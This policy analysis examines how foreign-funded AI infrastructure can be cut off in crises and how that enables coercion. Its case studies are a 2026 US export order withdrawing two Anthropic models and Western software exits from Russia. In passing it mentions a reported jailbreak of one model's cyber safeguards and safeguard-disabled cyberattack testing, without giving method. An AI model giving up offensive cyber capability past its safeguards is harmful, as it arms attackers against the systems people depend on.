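# Foreign-funded AI infrastructure and the risk of coercion in international crises

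## How foreign-funded AI infrastructure can be cut off, and by whom

Foreign-funded AI infrastructure is the data centres, chips, cloud services and models that people in one country rely on and that companies or governments elsewhere wholly or partly finance, own or operate. Most countries that use advanced AI depend on it. The United States and China together control about ninety per cent of the computing power behind the leading models, according to an index of national AI capacity cited in *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026). *Is AI Sovereignty Possible?* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) concludes that almost no country could supply every part for itself, because a few suppliers dominate many stages of production, from mining to the finished model.

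A government in a dispute with a foreign power may worry that the other side might switch off the AI it relies on, or threaten to, and demand something in return. Foreign companies are exposed too, because the host government can send police into a data center they spent billions of dollars on, or cut its power. How much either side can do depends heavily on which part of the infrastructure is at stake.

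### The five layers

Some analysts divide AI infrastructure into as many as ten layers, but five are enough to show where it can be cut off. The cutoff speeds below are order-of-magnitude estimates based on how each layer works.

| Layer | Who can stop it | By what act | Roughly how fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site and power | Host state; lender, mainly during construction | Seizure, power cut, loss of permits; loan refusal or recall | Hours for a power cut; weeks or months for a seizure or loan recall |
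| Chips | Home government of the chip supplier | Refusal of an export licence | New deliveries stop at once; installed chips run on for years |
| Cloud operation | Operator; its home government | Account suspension, withdrawal of staff, end of updates | Minutes to days for accounts; months before missing updates do serious harm |
| Access to a model on its developer's servers | Developer; its home government | Account suspension, licence requirement | Hours to days |
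| Weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) | Developer and its home government, for future versions only | End of new releases | Existing copies keep working but fall behind |

The host state has the most power over the physical site, and often has little power over the rest of the infrastructure. In much of Latin America, Africa and Asia, governments provide land and electricity while foreign firms keep the chips and the models, according to *Combatting AI Coercion and the Unexpected Climate Dividend*, an essay in the American law and policy journal *Just Security*. Backup generators may keep a data centre running for a day or several days without the grid, but they don't help if police block access to the site.

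Chips, by contrast, generally keep working without their maker's permission once installed, so refusing an export licence affects growth and replacement. Kazakhstan waited a long time for its first supercomputer because American export controls held up the Nvidia chips, according to *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* (Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues, 2026). The same controls would have had much less effect on a country that already had its chips.

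Cloud operation is the software and staff that divide a data center's machines among customers. Whoever holds the administrator accounts can lock customers out, even from another continent. European governments are aware of this risk, and American cloud companies now sell them "sovereign" versions of their services with extra local controls. Microsoft and Amazon Web Services (AWS) have promised to fight in court any order to suspend their European services. Meinhardt and colleagues read this promise as an admission that the services remain under American jurisdiction. That seems right, because the companies would have no reason to make the promise if they could never receive such an order. Customers may also lose service during the lawsuit unless a judge puts the order on hold first.

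Access to a model over the internet is the easiest layer to cut, because the user has no copy of the model. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department made the developer Anthropic withdraw two models worldwide with a single letter. Developers of open-weight models publish the weights, and nobody can remotely recall a copy once it has been downloaded. But a copy is useless without machines to run it. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. Even compressed to half a byte each, they fill 1.4 terabytes, far more than one AI chip can hold in memory. So a country that downloads the weights as insurance still needs a supply of chips and someone to operate them.

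### Owning, funding, hosting and operating

Ownership alone does not determine who controls a data centre. Suppose a mid-sized country has a $2 billion data centre outside its capital. A local telephone company owns the building and the machines. A foreign state bank lent $1.4 billion of the cost. An American cloud company runs the data centre under a long contract, and the country's ministries, banks and hospitals use it every day.

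The bank has the most money at stake but little control over the machines. During construction it can stop paying out the loan, which could leave the data centre unfinished and unusable. Once the data centre opens, the bank can usually demand early repayment only if the borrower breaks the loan terms, and it would probably have to recover the money through the host country's courts. The American operator has lent nothing and owns none of the facility, but it could lock the ministries out immediately. The American government can give the operator orders and refuse a licence for the next batch of chips.

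The host state can seize the building at any time, but it would get the machines without the people and software that run them, and its own hospitals would be among the first to suffer. The telephone company legally owns everything but can do little with it. Canada is a milder, real example. It committed $2 billion to sovereign AI infrastructure, but Just Security notes that American cloud providers subject to American law operate key facilities.

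### How much of the world's capacity American companies operate

Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2026) provide the best available count of operators in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, using a dataset of 775 data centre projects outside the United States. They asked Perplexity, an AI search tool, whether each of 193 countries had any "sovereign compute projects", such as data centres, supercomputers or partnerships with large companies. Where the tool found nothing clear, they searched Google and industry databases. They checked every entry by hand and recorded 26 variables for each project, including its investment value and its operator's nationality. A company counted as an operator if it ran the facility or provided cloud services there, but not if it only lent money or sold hardware. When collection ended in the third quarter of 2024, the dataset covered projects in 123 countries,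 together worth $360 billion, though some were still only planned.

American companies operated 18% of the projects, but those projects accounted for 48% of the total investment value. Among projects with a reported AI use, the American-operated share of value was 56%. Domestic operators accounted for 11% of total value. Every AI project whose chips the researchers could identify used American designs.

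Richardson and colleagues argue that this gives the United States a legal basis to act abroad, because international law lets a state claim authority over its own nationals, including companies, wherever they operate. Another firm estimates that 54% of the world's compute capacity is in the United States. Adding 48% of the remaining 46% brings the share over which the United States could have some legal claim to about 76%.

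The 76% is less certain than the 48%. It assumes that dollars track computing power and that a sample containing planned projects resembles the capacity now running. The search question may also have favoured projects that governments advertise as sovereign, and China's facilities are probably undercounted. The 48% is uncertain too, because 36% of the value had no identifiable operator. Excluding that portion raises the American share to 75%. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* also puts foreign operators as a whole at about 53% of value. This looks slightly high, because it counts all Chinese-operated projects as foreign, while an appendix shows that Chinese operators outside China account for only about 1% of value. A figure of about 49% fits better. The data also predate the May 2025 agreements to build frontier data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, which Brookings'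 *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* treats as a security question for the United States itself.

Even with these corrections, American operators dominate the costly projects. Richardson and colleagues raise a more serious caution, which is that jurisdiction does not guarantee control. Several governments can claim authority over one building, and the outcome depends on enforcement, existing agreements and whether the company cooperates.

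### What counts as coercion

Coercion means threatening or imposing a loss to make another party change its behaviour, so the same event can be coercion or something else depending on its purpose. If the ministries using the invented data centre lost their access one morning, for example, the loss alone would not show that they were being coerced.

A cutoff is coercion if Washington has told the host that access will return once the host drops a tax on American firms. It is denial if Washington does not want the host's army to have advanced AI, whatever the host does. The American restrictions on exporting strong encryption in the 1990s were denial, since they aimed to keep secure communications from adversaries. If the operator cuts access because a sanctions law forbids the service, that is legal compliance. If the operator leaves because the contract loses money, that is a commercial exit.

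An attacker can physically disable AI infrastructure without owning, funding, supplying or operating any of it. On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones hit AWS facilities in the Gulf. Latitude Media's *Trump called renewables a security threat* reports that the strikes affected only three of the region's 233 operating data centres, but banking and payment services went offline. An attack can also serve a demand, but the leverage then comes from weapons, and a country that built and ran all its own infrastructure would still be exposed to it.

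These categories overlap in practice. An operator may only be obeying the law while the government that wrote it is coercing someone, so each party has to be considered separately. Because governments also make demands in private or leave them unspoken, a useful test is whether the target could have done anything to restore the supply. Just Security defines AI coercion more loosely, as using or withholding AI "to influence another nation". That definition would include a generous offer of cheap computing, and it makes denial hard to distinguish from a threat.

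### Why dependence can give power

The standard account of dependence as a source of power comes from the economist Albert Hirschman, whose *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945) drew on Nazi Germany's trade with its smaller neighbours in south-eastern Europe. Hirschman distinguished the supply effect of trade, which gives a state goods that make it stronger, from the influence effect, which gives it power over its partners because it could stop trading with them. That influence depends on how much the partner gains from the trade, how long and painful the adjustment to losing it would be, and how many people in the partner country have an interest in keeping it going.

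Leverage depends on the difference between the two sides' losses. Suppose a country's hospitals buy $200 million of AI services a year from a company with revenue of $200 billion. A break would cost the company a thousandth of its sales. The hospitals might lose their scheduling and scan reading and spend a year rebuilding. In money terms, the hospitals' government should concede at most what losing the service would cost. Hirschman's argument also explains why a supplier might sell at a low price for years, since the low price makes the customer more dependent.

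Hirschman looked mainly at pairs of countries, while *Weaponised interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) looks at networks. Businesses tend to join the network that others already use, so traffic comes to pass through a few hubs, and most of the important ones are in rich countries, above all the United States. A state with authority over a hub can watch what passes through it, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, and can shut others out, which they call the chokepoint effect. It can do either to a target that trades little with it directly, as long as the target cannot easily avoid the hub.

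Besides authority over the hub, a state needs laws and agencies that let it give the hub orders. In 2019, Farrell and Newman judged that the United States and its allies could both monitor other states and cut them off in financial messaging, but that on the internet the United States could only monitor them because it lacked domestic institutions that could cut them off. Export control law has since filled part of that gap for AI models. Woodward and Rogoyski call the June 2026 directive the closing of a chokepoint, though they add that the hub in this case is a handful of products and the cloud that serves them.

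A company's safeguards can protect customers from surveillance without protecting them from being cut off. Microsoft, for example, lets some customers hold their own encryption keys outside its cloud so that it cannot read their data, but this does not keep the service running.

In both theories, the supplier has the advantage. Raymond Vernon's *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971) explains how a host state can gain it instead. Before a foreign company invests, it can go elsewhere, so the host offers generous terms. After investing, the company cannot move its mine or refinery. Local people learn the business, the profits begin to look excessive, and the host raises taxes or takes the property. Vernon called this the obsolescing bargain.

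The evidence reviewed in *From the Obsolescing Bargain to the Political Bargaining Model* (Eden, Lenway and Schuler, 2004) fits the theory less neatly. When Chile nationalised its copper mines in 1971, the American firm Kennecott, which had built alliances in Chile and abroad, recovered nearly the full value of its investment, while Anaconda, which had no allies in Chile, got nothing. In manufacturing, and especially in high technology, the bargain seldom turned against the investor. Foreign carmakers in Mexico grew stronger after entry, partly because the government wanted technology they had yet to deliver. Some of this research measured bargaining power by the share of the subsidiary that the investor kept, which would miss cases where the host left ownership alone but put pressure on the firm in other ways. Still, the pattern makes sense, because a host is slow to seize a factory that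 will be out of date in three years without its owner.

A data centre resembles a mine in some ways and a car factory in others. The land, building and grid connection are sunk costs, so Vernon's logic applies to them in full. But the chips age and the software needs constant updates. As long as the best models keep improving and come from abroad, the operator still has something to withhold. A host would therefore probably bargain hard over taxes, electricity prices and local access, but hesitate to seize the data centre. If open-weight models became good enough for most public services, and the host's own engineers could run them, the host would gain bargaining power.

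### When a threat should work

Dependence alone does not produce concessions. Coercion also requires a demand that the target can understand and meet. The party making the demand must control the supply, which is difficult when a lender, an operator and two governments each control part of it. Substitution must also be costly or slow, because the threat is only an inconvenience if another provider can take over within days.

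The threat must also be credible, but cutting off a customer usually hurts the supplier too. The immediate loss may be small, as with the hospitals, but a supplier that uses its leverage, or merely reminds people of it, gives its other foreign customers a reason to end their dependence. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian signal of its GPS satellites until 2000 and kept the ability to deny it in a crisis. Europe, Russia and China spent tens of billions of dollars on satellite systems of their own, and Woodward and Rogoyski see the same incentive in AI.

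Finally, the target needs some assurance that the pressure will stop if it gives in. Thomas Schelling made this point about military threats in *Arms and Influence* (1966), and it also applies here. A government that can cut off a service overnight with a letter has little trouble making its threat believable, but much more trouble convincing the target that it won't make another demand next year. A target that expects a second demand may prefer to accept the loss now and start looking for a replacement.

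Episodes can be compared on these terms by asking five questions. Did the lender, the operator, the host or a home government cut the supply or threaten to? What, if anything, did it demand? How quickly did the target lose the supply? How long did it take to find a replacement? Did the target eventually concede, hold out, retaliate or turn to another supplier?

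## The worldwide withdrawal of two American AI models in June 2026

On the afternoon of Friday 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department sent a letter to Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models. Within hours, Anthropic switched off its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, for every customer in the world. Washington had restricted sales of AI chips for years, but *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) identifies this as the first time the US government enforced export controls on access to a model. Foreign users lost a service because of a decision by the operator's home government. It is less clear whether Washington was coercing anyone, and if so whom.

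### From the first letter to the return of access

Anthropic had released both models on 9 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that they are the same underlying model. Fable went to the general public with strong safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. Mythos has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme.

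Anthropic received the letter at 5:21 pm, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). In the letter, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told the company that it now needed a licence to supply either model to any destination abroad, or to any "foreign person" wherever that person was. Bloomberg saw a copy, and its report, which appears in News Times as *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), notes that Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restriction was necessary. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, as well as users such as a French student in Boston or a bank in Paris.

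Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone, Americans included. Its older models stayed online. After two weeks of talks with officials, Lutnick sent a second letter on 26 June. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the letter allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos, without a licence, to a list of named organisations and their foreign employees, and to Anthropic's own foreign staff. Fable stayed under the original restriction. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time".

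Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after eighteen days, and Fable returned to users worldwide on 1 July. Mythos returned only to a set of American organisations, while Anthropic continued negotiating over access for its other partners.

Lutnick attached conditions to lifting the restrictions. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Anthropic agreed to look for and deal with security risks, report malicious activity, and work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models. The department could bring the restrictions back if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments. Anthropic also promised to give government testers early access to its most capable models, along with staff time and "a significant compute allocation".

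### Two accounts of the danger

The dispute began when Amazon researchers reported a jailbreak, a way past some of Fable's safeguards. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) says that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, took the finding to the Treasury Secretary, and that the order followed within about 24 hours. Amazon invests in Anthropic, supplies it with computing power and competes with it. A funder's warning therefore helped cause the withdrawal, although it isn't clear that Amazon wanted that.

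David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, gave the government's side. He said officials had asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or pull the model, and that the export order was a last resort after Anthropic refused. He said the company had put its product ahead of safety, and he compared what the jailbreak made possible to a working cyber weapon.

Anthropic called the jailbreak narrow and the order a misunderstanding. It said the flaws Fable had found were minor and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them too. It also disputes that officials ever really asked for its cooperation. In an essay for the Washington think tank CEPA, Elly Rostoum reports Anthropic's claim that it received a 90-minute ultimatum and no technical details.

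The published evidence supports Anthropic's view of the size of the danger, but all of it comes from the company, and the government has not published its case. In Anthropic's later tests, several weaker models, including some of its own older ones, could reproduce the results in Amazon's report. Anthropic still trained a new filter that stops the technique in more than 99% of cases but also refuses more harmless requests. According to Anthropic, the Commerce Department's own AI testers agreed that both the old and new safeguards were extraordinarily strong. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce bureau in charge of export controls, told a House committee in July that the order rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks. He also said that other departments had not reviewed the order because letters of this kind don't require it (S&P Global, 2026).

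Earlier in 2026 the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company sought limits on military uses of its models, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the export order. Some observers therefore saw the order as retaliation. The treatment of OpenAI counts somewhat against that reading. On 26 June OpenAI released its new model GPT-5.6 only to a short list of government-approved partners, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. But OpenAI did this at the government's request and never had to withdraw a model already on sale.

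### Whether using a model remotely is an export

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives the Commerce Department its power over civilian exports. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security applies the Act through the Export Administration Regulations, which cover physical goods and intangible "technology" such as designs. To control something new, the bureau can write a public rule and invite comments, which takes time.

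An "is-informed" letter is much quicker. The bureau privately tells one company that it needs a licence for a certain kind of transaction, and the requirement applies at once. Commerce has sent such letters fairly regularly to American makers of chips and chipmaking equipment, usually about particular customers in China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* says that the tool is not new but that the breadth of the June order is unprecedented.

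The letter's legal citations were a poor fit for a licence requirement that applied to every foreigner. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that Lutnick relied partly on a rule about military intelligence users in a short list of countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. He did not explain what military intelligence use the models had. His other citation was a section of the 2018 Act that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

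Export rules also apply to foreigners inside the United States. Under the "deemed export" rule, a company that releases controlled technology to a foreign person on American soil has legally exported it to that person's home country. For example, a chip designer in California who gives controlled blueprints to an Indian colleague there has exported them to India. The rule applies only to releases of technology or source code, the human-readable text of a program.

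Anthropic probably releases neither when somebody uses Fable. The user's question goes to a data centre, the model computes a reply there, and the reply is sent back, while the weights stay in the data centre. Harvard Law Review calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat this as a release, citing the department's own past positions. In 2016 the bureau explained that potential access to technology is not in itself a release, and it has long treated cloud computing as a service outside the regulations.

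Commerce could reply that access leaks the technology anyway, because a rival can ask a model an enormous number of questions and train its own model on the answers. Anthropic has itself complained of Chinese laboratories doing this, which is called distillation. But in a similar case, the deemed-export rule leaves out object code, the compiled version of a program that a computer runs, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

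Rozenshtein sets out a better argument, based on the models' replies. Under the regulations, "technology" includes information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, such as software for cyberattacks, so a reply containing that information might count as an export. This would justify controls on dangerous replies, but Lutnick's order also blocked harmless requests, such as a Dutch user asking Fable for a recipe. To defend the full ban, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not be trusted to withhold dangerous information.

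Weights would be the easiest thing to control, because they are clearly technology. The Biden administration wrote a rule that would have put the weights of some models on the export control list, but the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule. Even if such a rule had been in force, it would mostly have affected foreign employees who handle weights at the developer, because customers never receive them. The Treasury's sanctions rules cover some cloud services, but they rest on a different statute, so they don't settle whether export controls do too.

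In Congress, the Remote Access Security Act would address this gap by extending export controls to foreigners who use a controlled item over a network. *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act* (2025), from Senator Dave McCormick's office, presents the Senate version as necessary because the 2018 Act does not explicitly address remote access. The House passed its version by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026. It then went to the Senate banking committee, where The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act* lists it as still pending. If the Senate doesn't pass it before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

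That vote suggests that many members thought existing law did not cover remote use. It isn't conclusive, since legislators sometimes pass a law to confirm a power that an agency already claims. But IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026) reports that on 26 June, the day of Lutnick's second letter, two House members introduced another bill, arguing that foreign customers could still rent restricted chips through the cloud. It would be odd if the law let a foreign company rent the chips but forbade it to query a model running on them.

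A court might have settled whether the order was lawful. Legion LegalTech, an American legal software company, lost access because it employs developers who work from Canada. On 23 June it sued the government and asked a federal judge in Washington to cancel the order. According to TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*, Legion argued that no export control category covers a model in the cloud. It also invoked the major questions doctrine, which requires the executive to have clear permission from Congress for decisions of great economic importance. The Supreme Court had struck down the president's emergency tariffs on that basis in February, so the argument had a fair chance of succeeding.

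The judge never ruled on whether the order was lawful because Legion dropped the suit once access returned, as its lawyers record in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. The order may well have been unlawful, but that did not help the models' foreign users. Anthropic objected in public and complied the same evening, as most companies would under threat of criminal penalties. A government could therefore use this power throughout a three-week crisis even if it later lost in court.

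### What customers lost and what allied governments asked for

The practical damage was probably modest. Fable had been on sale for only three days, so few customers could have built much on it, and they could return to Anthropic's previous model or switch to a competitor the same day. Legion, however, told the court that the loss was eroding its viability. A company seeking an emergency ruling has good reason to describe its losses in the strongest terms, but a small firm with developers abroad could have been in real trouble.

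Mythos was harder to replace. Anthropic describes it as more effective than any other model at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, and Axios reports that its removal weakened the cyber capabilities of American allies. But much of Europe had never had it. *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models* (Rose, Rinke and Payne, 2026) notes that no European bank had access, and that the European Union was still asking for Mythos so that it could study the risks. After the order ended, the EU still didn't know whether it would get access.

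Businesses and government users in allied countries lost access "without any contractual remedy", as Woodward and Rogoyski put it. Cloud contracts commonly excuse a supplier that stops a service because the law requires it, so customers had little reason to expect Anthropic to pay damages for obeying Lutnick.

The political reaction was much larger than the damage, because governments were thinking about the next such order. The leaders of the G7, a group of seven rich democracies, happened to be meeting in the French town of Évian that week. At the opening dinner, several delegations talked to Lutnick and other American officials about a "trusted partners" scheme that would exempt selected countries or companies from the ban. The leaders jointly promised at the end of the summit to cooperate more closely on advanced AI, according to *G7-ledere lover tættere samarbejde om kunstig intelligens*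 (2026), an article in the Danish newspaper B.T., but they announced no scheme.

Mark Carney, the Canadian prime minister, drew a different lesson and called for Canada to "build out and diversify". Some of this activity predated the order. *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance* (Chan, 2026) mentions a European Commission package to promote homegrown AI and a Canadian plan to help middle powers develop alternatives to the large American companies. Both came out at the start of June, before Lutnick wrote to Anthropic, but the order gave their supporters a very good example to cite.

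In late June, the EU joined Pax Silica, an American initiative to build a Western supply chain for AI. It sent Roberto Viola, its most senior digital official, to sign the declaration, and his first request was for assured access to American chips and models. *Washington Could Defuse Europe's "Kill Switch" Fears* (Reiners, 2026) reports that the EU did not get even an informal promise of access. Washington had, however, informally promised that the EU would not have to copy American controls on chip exports, and France dropped its objection to joining only after hearing this. Reiners adds that by October the United States had further tightened its controls on the most advanced models.

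### Open-weight models as a hedge

Users who want protection from another such order can download an open-weight model and run it themselves. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) describes a rush towards this option. The Chinese company Z.ai released its open model GLM-5.2 the day after the shutdown. A day later, Rio de Janeiro's city government published a model built on one from the Chinese company Alibaba. Sakana AI, a Japanese laboratory, advertised its new system as free of "the risk of export controls".

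Graylin and Rosenwasser present all three announcements as responses to the order. The order may have affected their timing and advertising, but large models take a long time to build, so the work must have begun for other reasons. They also cite figures from OpenRouter, a service that lets software developers send requests to many different models. Chinese open-weight models rose from under 2% of its traffic in late 2024 to about 61% of use among the top models in 2026. This is a big change, but it spans well over a year, and OpenRouter's customers already switch easily between models. We can't tell from these figures whether ministries and banks are leaving American suppliers.

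For ordinary office work, the best open models are close enough to the American ones that a forced switch might be tolerable, but the gap is wider in cybersecurity. British and American government testers had Moonshot's Kimi K3 attack a simulated company network, where a full break-in takes 32 steps. Woodward and Rogoyski report that it reached step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the leading American models. It completed the attack once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models did so six or seven times. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, so the versions customers use would have done less well. The result still suggests that a country which lost Mythos and turned to Kimi would have a usable but clearly weaker tool.

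The Chinese alternative is also subject to a home government. On 16 October 2026, China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) explains that the controls would apply when a company deploys a restricted model abroad, but not when foreigners use one through a website, app or programming interface. Technology that is already public would be exempt, and open-source exports would go through simplified licensing. The ministry said that most AI technology would stay freely exportable. Until the final list takes effect, exporters of the listed technologies have to register in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

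This is almost the reverse of the American order. Lutnick's letter cut off remote access and could not have affected copies held abroad, though there were none. The Chinese draft covers what leaves the country and does not restrict remote access. A hospital that already runs Alibaba's model would keep it, but even with simplified licensing, Beijing would gain a say over whether the hospital gets the next version. The downloaded model would still protect the hospital well in a dispute lasting a few weeks, since it would work as well as before. Over two or three years that protection could weaken considerably, especially in cybersecurity, where attackers would be using newer models. Even before the draft appeared, Woodward and Rogoyski judged the open-weight hedge to be more politically exposed than people commonly assume.

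### Whom the order coerced

Washington denied foreign users access without asking anything of any foreign state. France or Canada could not have offered anything on 13 June that would have turned Fable back on, because the talks that ended the order were about Anthropic's safeguards. The letter did not cover Americans, but they also lost access because Anthropic could not tell them apart from its foreign customers.

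Anthropic's situation was different. By the government's account, officials made a demand, the company refused, and officials imposed a heavy loss. The loss ended after the company made commitments, with a warning that it could return. Under the definition used here, the company's home government coerced it, and succeeded in under three weeks. The coercion may have worked on other developers too. Kessler told the House committee that developers now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they ignore the voluntary process for showing new models to the government before release.

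This matters to foreign customers because a government would reach them through the operator. Anthropic did not fight the order in court, whereas Microsoft and Amazon have promised to fight such orders.

Rostoum concludes from this that the United States has shown that access to AI is "a foreign policy lever". In Rostoum's view, it can use this lever alone and with immediate effect everywhere, and allies have no real recourse. Reiners, also writing for CEPA, thinks European fears are overblown. Reiners sees the order as a hasty reaction to a reported jailbreak, made with the only tool available, and argues that the White House has less self-destructive ways to coerce its allies than ordering its most profitable companies to stop serving customers.

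Reiners is right that the June withdrawal was not an attempt to pressure Europe. An administration attempting that would have told Europe what it wanted, and probably would not have cut off American users. The argument that a shutdown would hurt the United States also holds, at least for a repeat of June. A long worldwide shutdown would have damaged confidence in the American AI industry, which is one reason Rozenshtein expected both sides to settle quickly. Tariffs also hurt an ally, but they bring in revenue.

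But a government that wanted concessions from one country could cut off that country alone. If the United States were in a dispute with Denmark, cutting off Danish accounts would cost the American companies a tiny part of their sales, and a threat that worked would cost them nothing directly. Alarm among other customers might still deter a public threat. It is less of a deterrent to a private threat or to a delay in answering a licence application, which officials can always explain as paperwork.

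The second letter matters more to the risk of coercion than the first. On 12 June Commerce could only restrict access broadly. By 26 June it had a list of approved organisations and could add or remove names at any time. Lutnick drew up the list to restore access, and all the organisations on it appear to have been American. If Commerce extended the same arrangement to foreign ministries and banks, as the G7 delegations wanted, it could cut off one of them without affecting the others.

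Washington's refusal to give the EU a guarantee can support either side of the argument. Reiners thinks Washington wants loyalty from its allies while keeping the right to use its dominance when convenient. A more innocent explanation is that no government would promise to keep supplying a model that might later turn out to be dangerous. Washington could avoid that difficulty with a narrower promise to restrict allied users only for a stated security reason, and only when it restricts American users in the same way. It would give up very little if it does not intend to use access as leverage.

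## The exit of Western cloud and software companies from Russia

Anthropic's customers lost Fable within hours and had it back in under three weeks. Russian companies lost Western cloud services and business software in stages from March 2022 to late 2024, and the EU was still adding to its bans in 2026. Russia also had much more to lose, because banks, factories and ministries across the country depended on this software. Its experience shows what a long cutoff does to a large economy, but it is a poor guide to a sudden one because most customers had about two years' warning.

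### The companies stop selling

Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, and Western technology companies began suspending business in Russia within days. The German business-software company SAP and the American hardware makers Cisco, Intel and AMD stopped sales before Microsoft, according to ITPro's *Microsoft suspends sales in Russia amid mass tech boycott*. Microsoft suspended all new sales on 4 March. Amazon stopped taking new AWS customers from Russia and Belarus that month, and Google paused new sign-ups for its cloud.

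Most existing customers kept the software and services they had. According to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Microsoft scales down Russia operations, which may affect more than 400 employees*, Microsoft cut its Russian staff in June 2022 but promised to keep honouring its contracts. Oracle, the American database company, left more abruptly. In The Record's *Russians will no longer be able to access Microsoft cloud services*, the director of a Russian computer manufacturers' association said that Oracle's customers lost even prepaid licences, and that distributors and customers ended up in court with one another. The same article reports that Microsoft announced in August 2023 that it would stop renewing Russian companies' licences.

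Sanctions law did not yet require most of these withdrawals. The Atlantic Council's *Russia's Digital Tech Isolationism* (2024) lists several motives, including worry about sanctions, fear for employees' safety and support for Ukraine. The companies also gave up fairly little. S&P Global quotes Amazon's statement that AWS had no data centres or offices in Russia and that its largest customers there were foreign companies. Microsoft called for peace but did not offer to resume sales in return for any action by the Russian government.

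### The European and American bans

On 18 December 2023 the EU made part of this withdrawal a legal requirement. The Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) 2023/2878* (2023) forbids companies under EU jurisdiction to supply the Russian government, or any organisation established in Russia, with software for business management or for industrial design and manufacture. The first category handles accounts, stock and payroll, and the second includes the programs engineers use to draw machine parts. Companies also may not finance such sales or give technical help with them. The ban covers updates and programs downloaded from a cloud, according to guidance in the European Commission's *Software* (2024).

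Suppliers had three months, until 20 March 2024, to end their existing contracts. Russian subsidiaries of companies from the EU, Switzerland and partner countries could keep receiving the software until 20 June, after which national authorities could license further supply. Access therefore depended largely on who owned a company. The ban does not apply to supplies needed for public health emergencies or natural disasters, and authorities can allow exceptions for civil nuclear power and for Russians who contribute to international open-source projects. The Commission's guidance also lets an EU supplier keep serving a multinational client that has a Russian affiliate, unless the client is really buying the software for Russia.

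The US Treasury followed on 12 June 2024, again with three months' notice. Its sanctions office, OFAC, barred Americans, and anyone supplying from the United States, from providing anyone in Russia with IT consultancy and design services, or with technical support or cloud services for the same two kinds of software. OFAC's *Publication of Russian Harmful Foreign Activities Sanctions Regulations Determination* (2024) exempts services to Russian businesses that Americans own or control, help with closing or selling a business that Russians do not own or control, and services for software that the Commerce Department allows. The ban took effect on 12 September. Four days later, the Commerce Department stopped exports of some of the software itself to Russia and Belarus, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *U.S., UK and EU Sanctions Alignment* (2024). A separate licence kept ordinary internet communications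 outside the Treasury's ban, according to B1's *New US sanctions* (2024).

These were public rules against a whole country, and customers could read them months before they took effect, whereas the 2026 letter to Anthropic was private and took effect immediately. According to Harvard Law Review, OFAC has no direct equivalent of that letter.

In March 2024, three months before the US Treasury announced its own ban, Microsoft wrote to its Russian customers that EU sanctions required it to end their subscriptions. A government that buys from an American cloud company may therefore have to worry about EU sanctions as well as American ones, because the large American companies do too much business in Europe to ignore European law.

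Microsoft then missed the deadline. It postponed the cutoff from 20 March to the end of the month, but the shutdowns began in mid-July. The Moscow Times' *Microsoft Blocks Russian Corporate Clients From Cloud Services, Vendor Says* (2024) cites Softline, a large Russian distributor of Microsoft products, for these dates. The regulation let national authorities permit services until 31 July if a company needed more time to wind down its Russian business. Microsoft may have had such a permit, which would explain the timing, but this is a guess. Russian companies could still use Microsoft's cloud nearly two and a half years after the invasion.

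### What stopped and what went on working

What a customer lost, and when, depended on where the software ran and how the customer had paid for it.

| Form of supply | What the customer loses | When it hurts | Usual way round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted service on the supplier's servers | The service and the data stored in it | The day the account closes | An account in a foreign company's name |
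| Subscription software on the customer's machines | The right to renew | When the subscription ends or the program fails its next check with the supplier | A foreign account or a pirated copy |
| Updates and technical support | Security fixes, new versions and expert help | Over months or years | Local contractors and unofficial copies of updates |
| Software with a permanent licence on the customer's machines | New copies only | Hardly at all until it needs an update | None needed at first |

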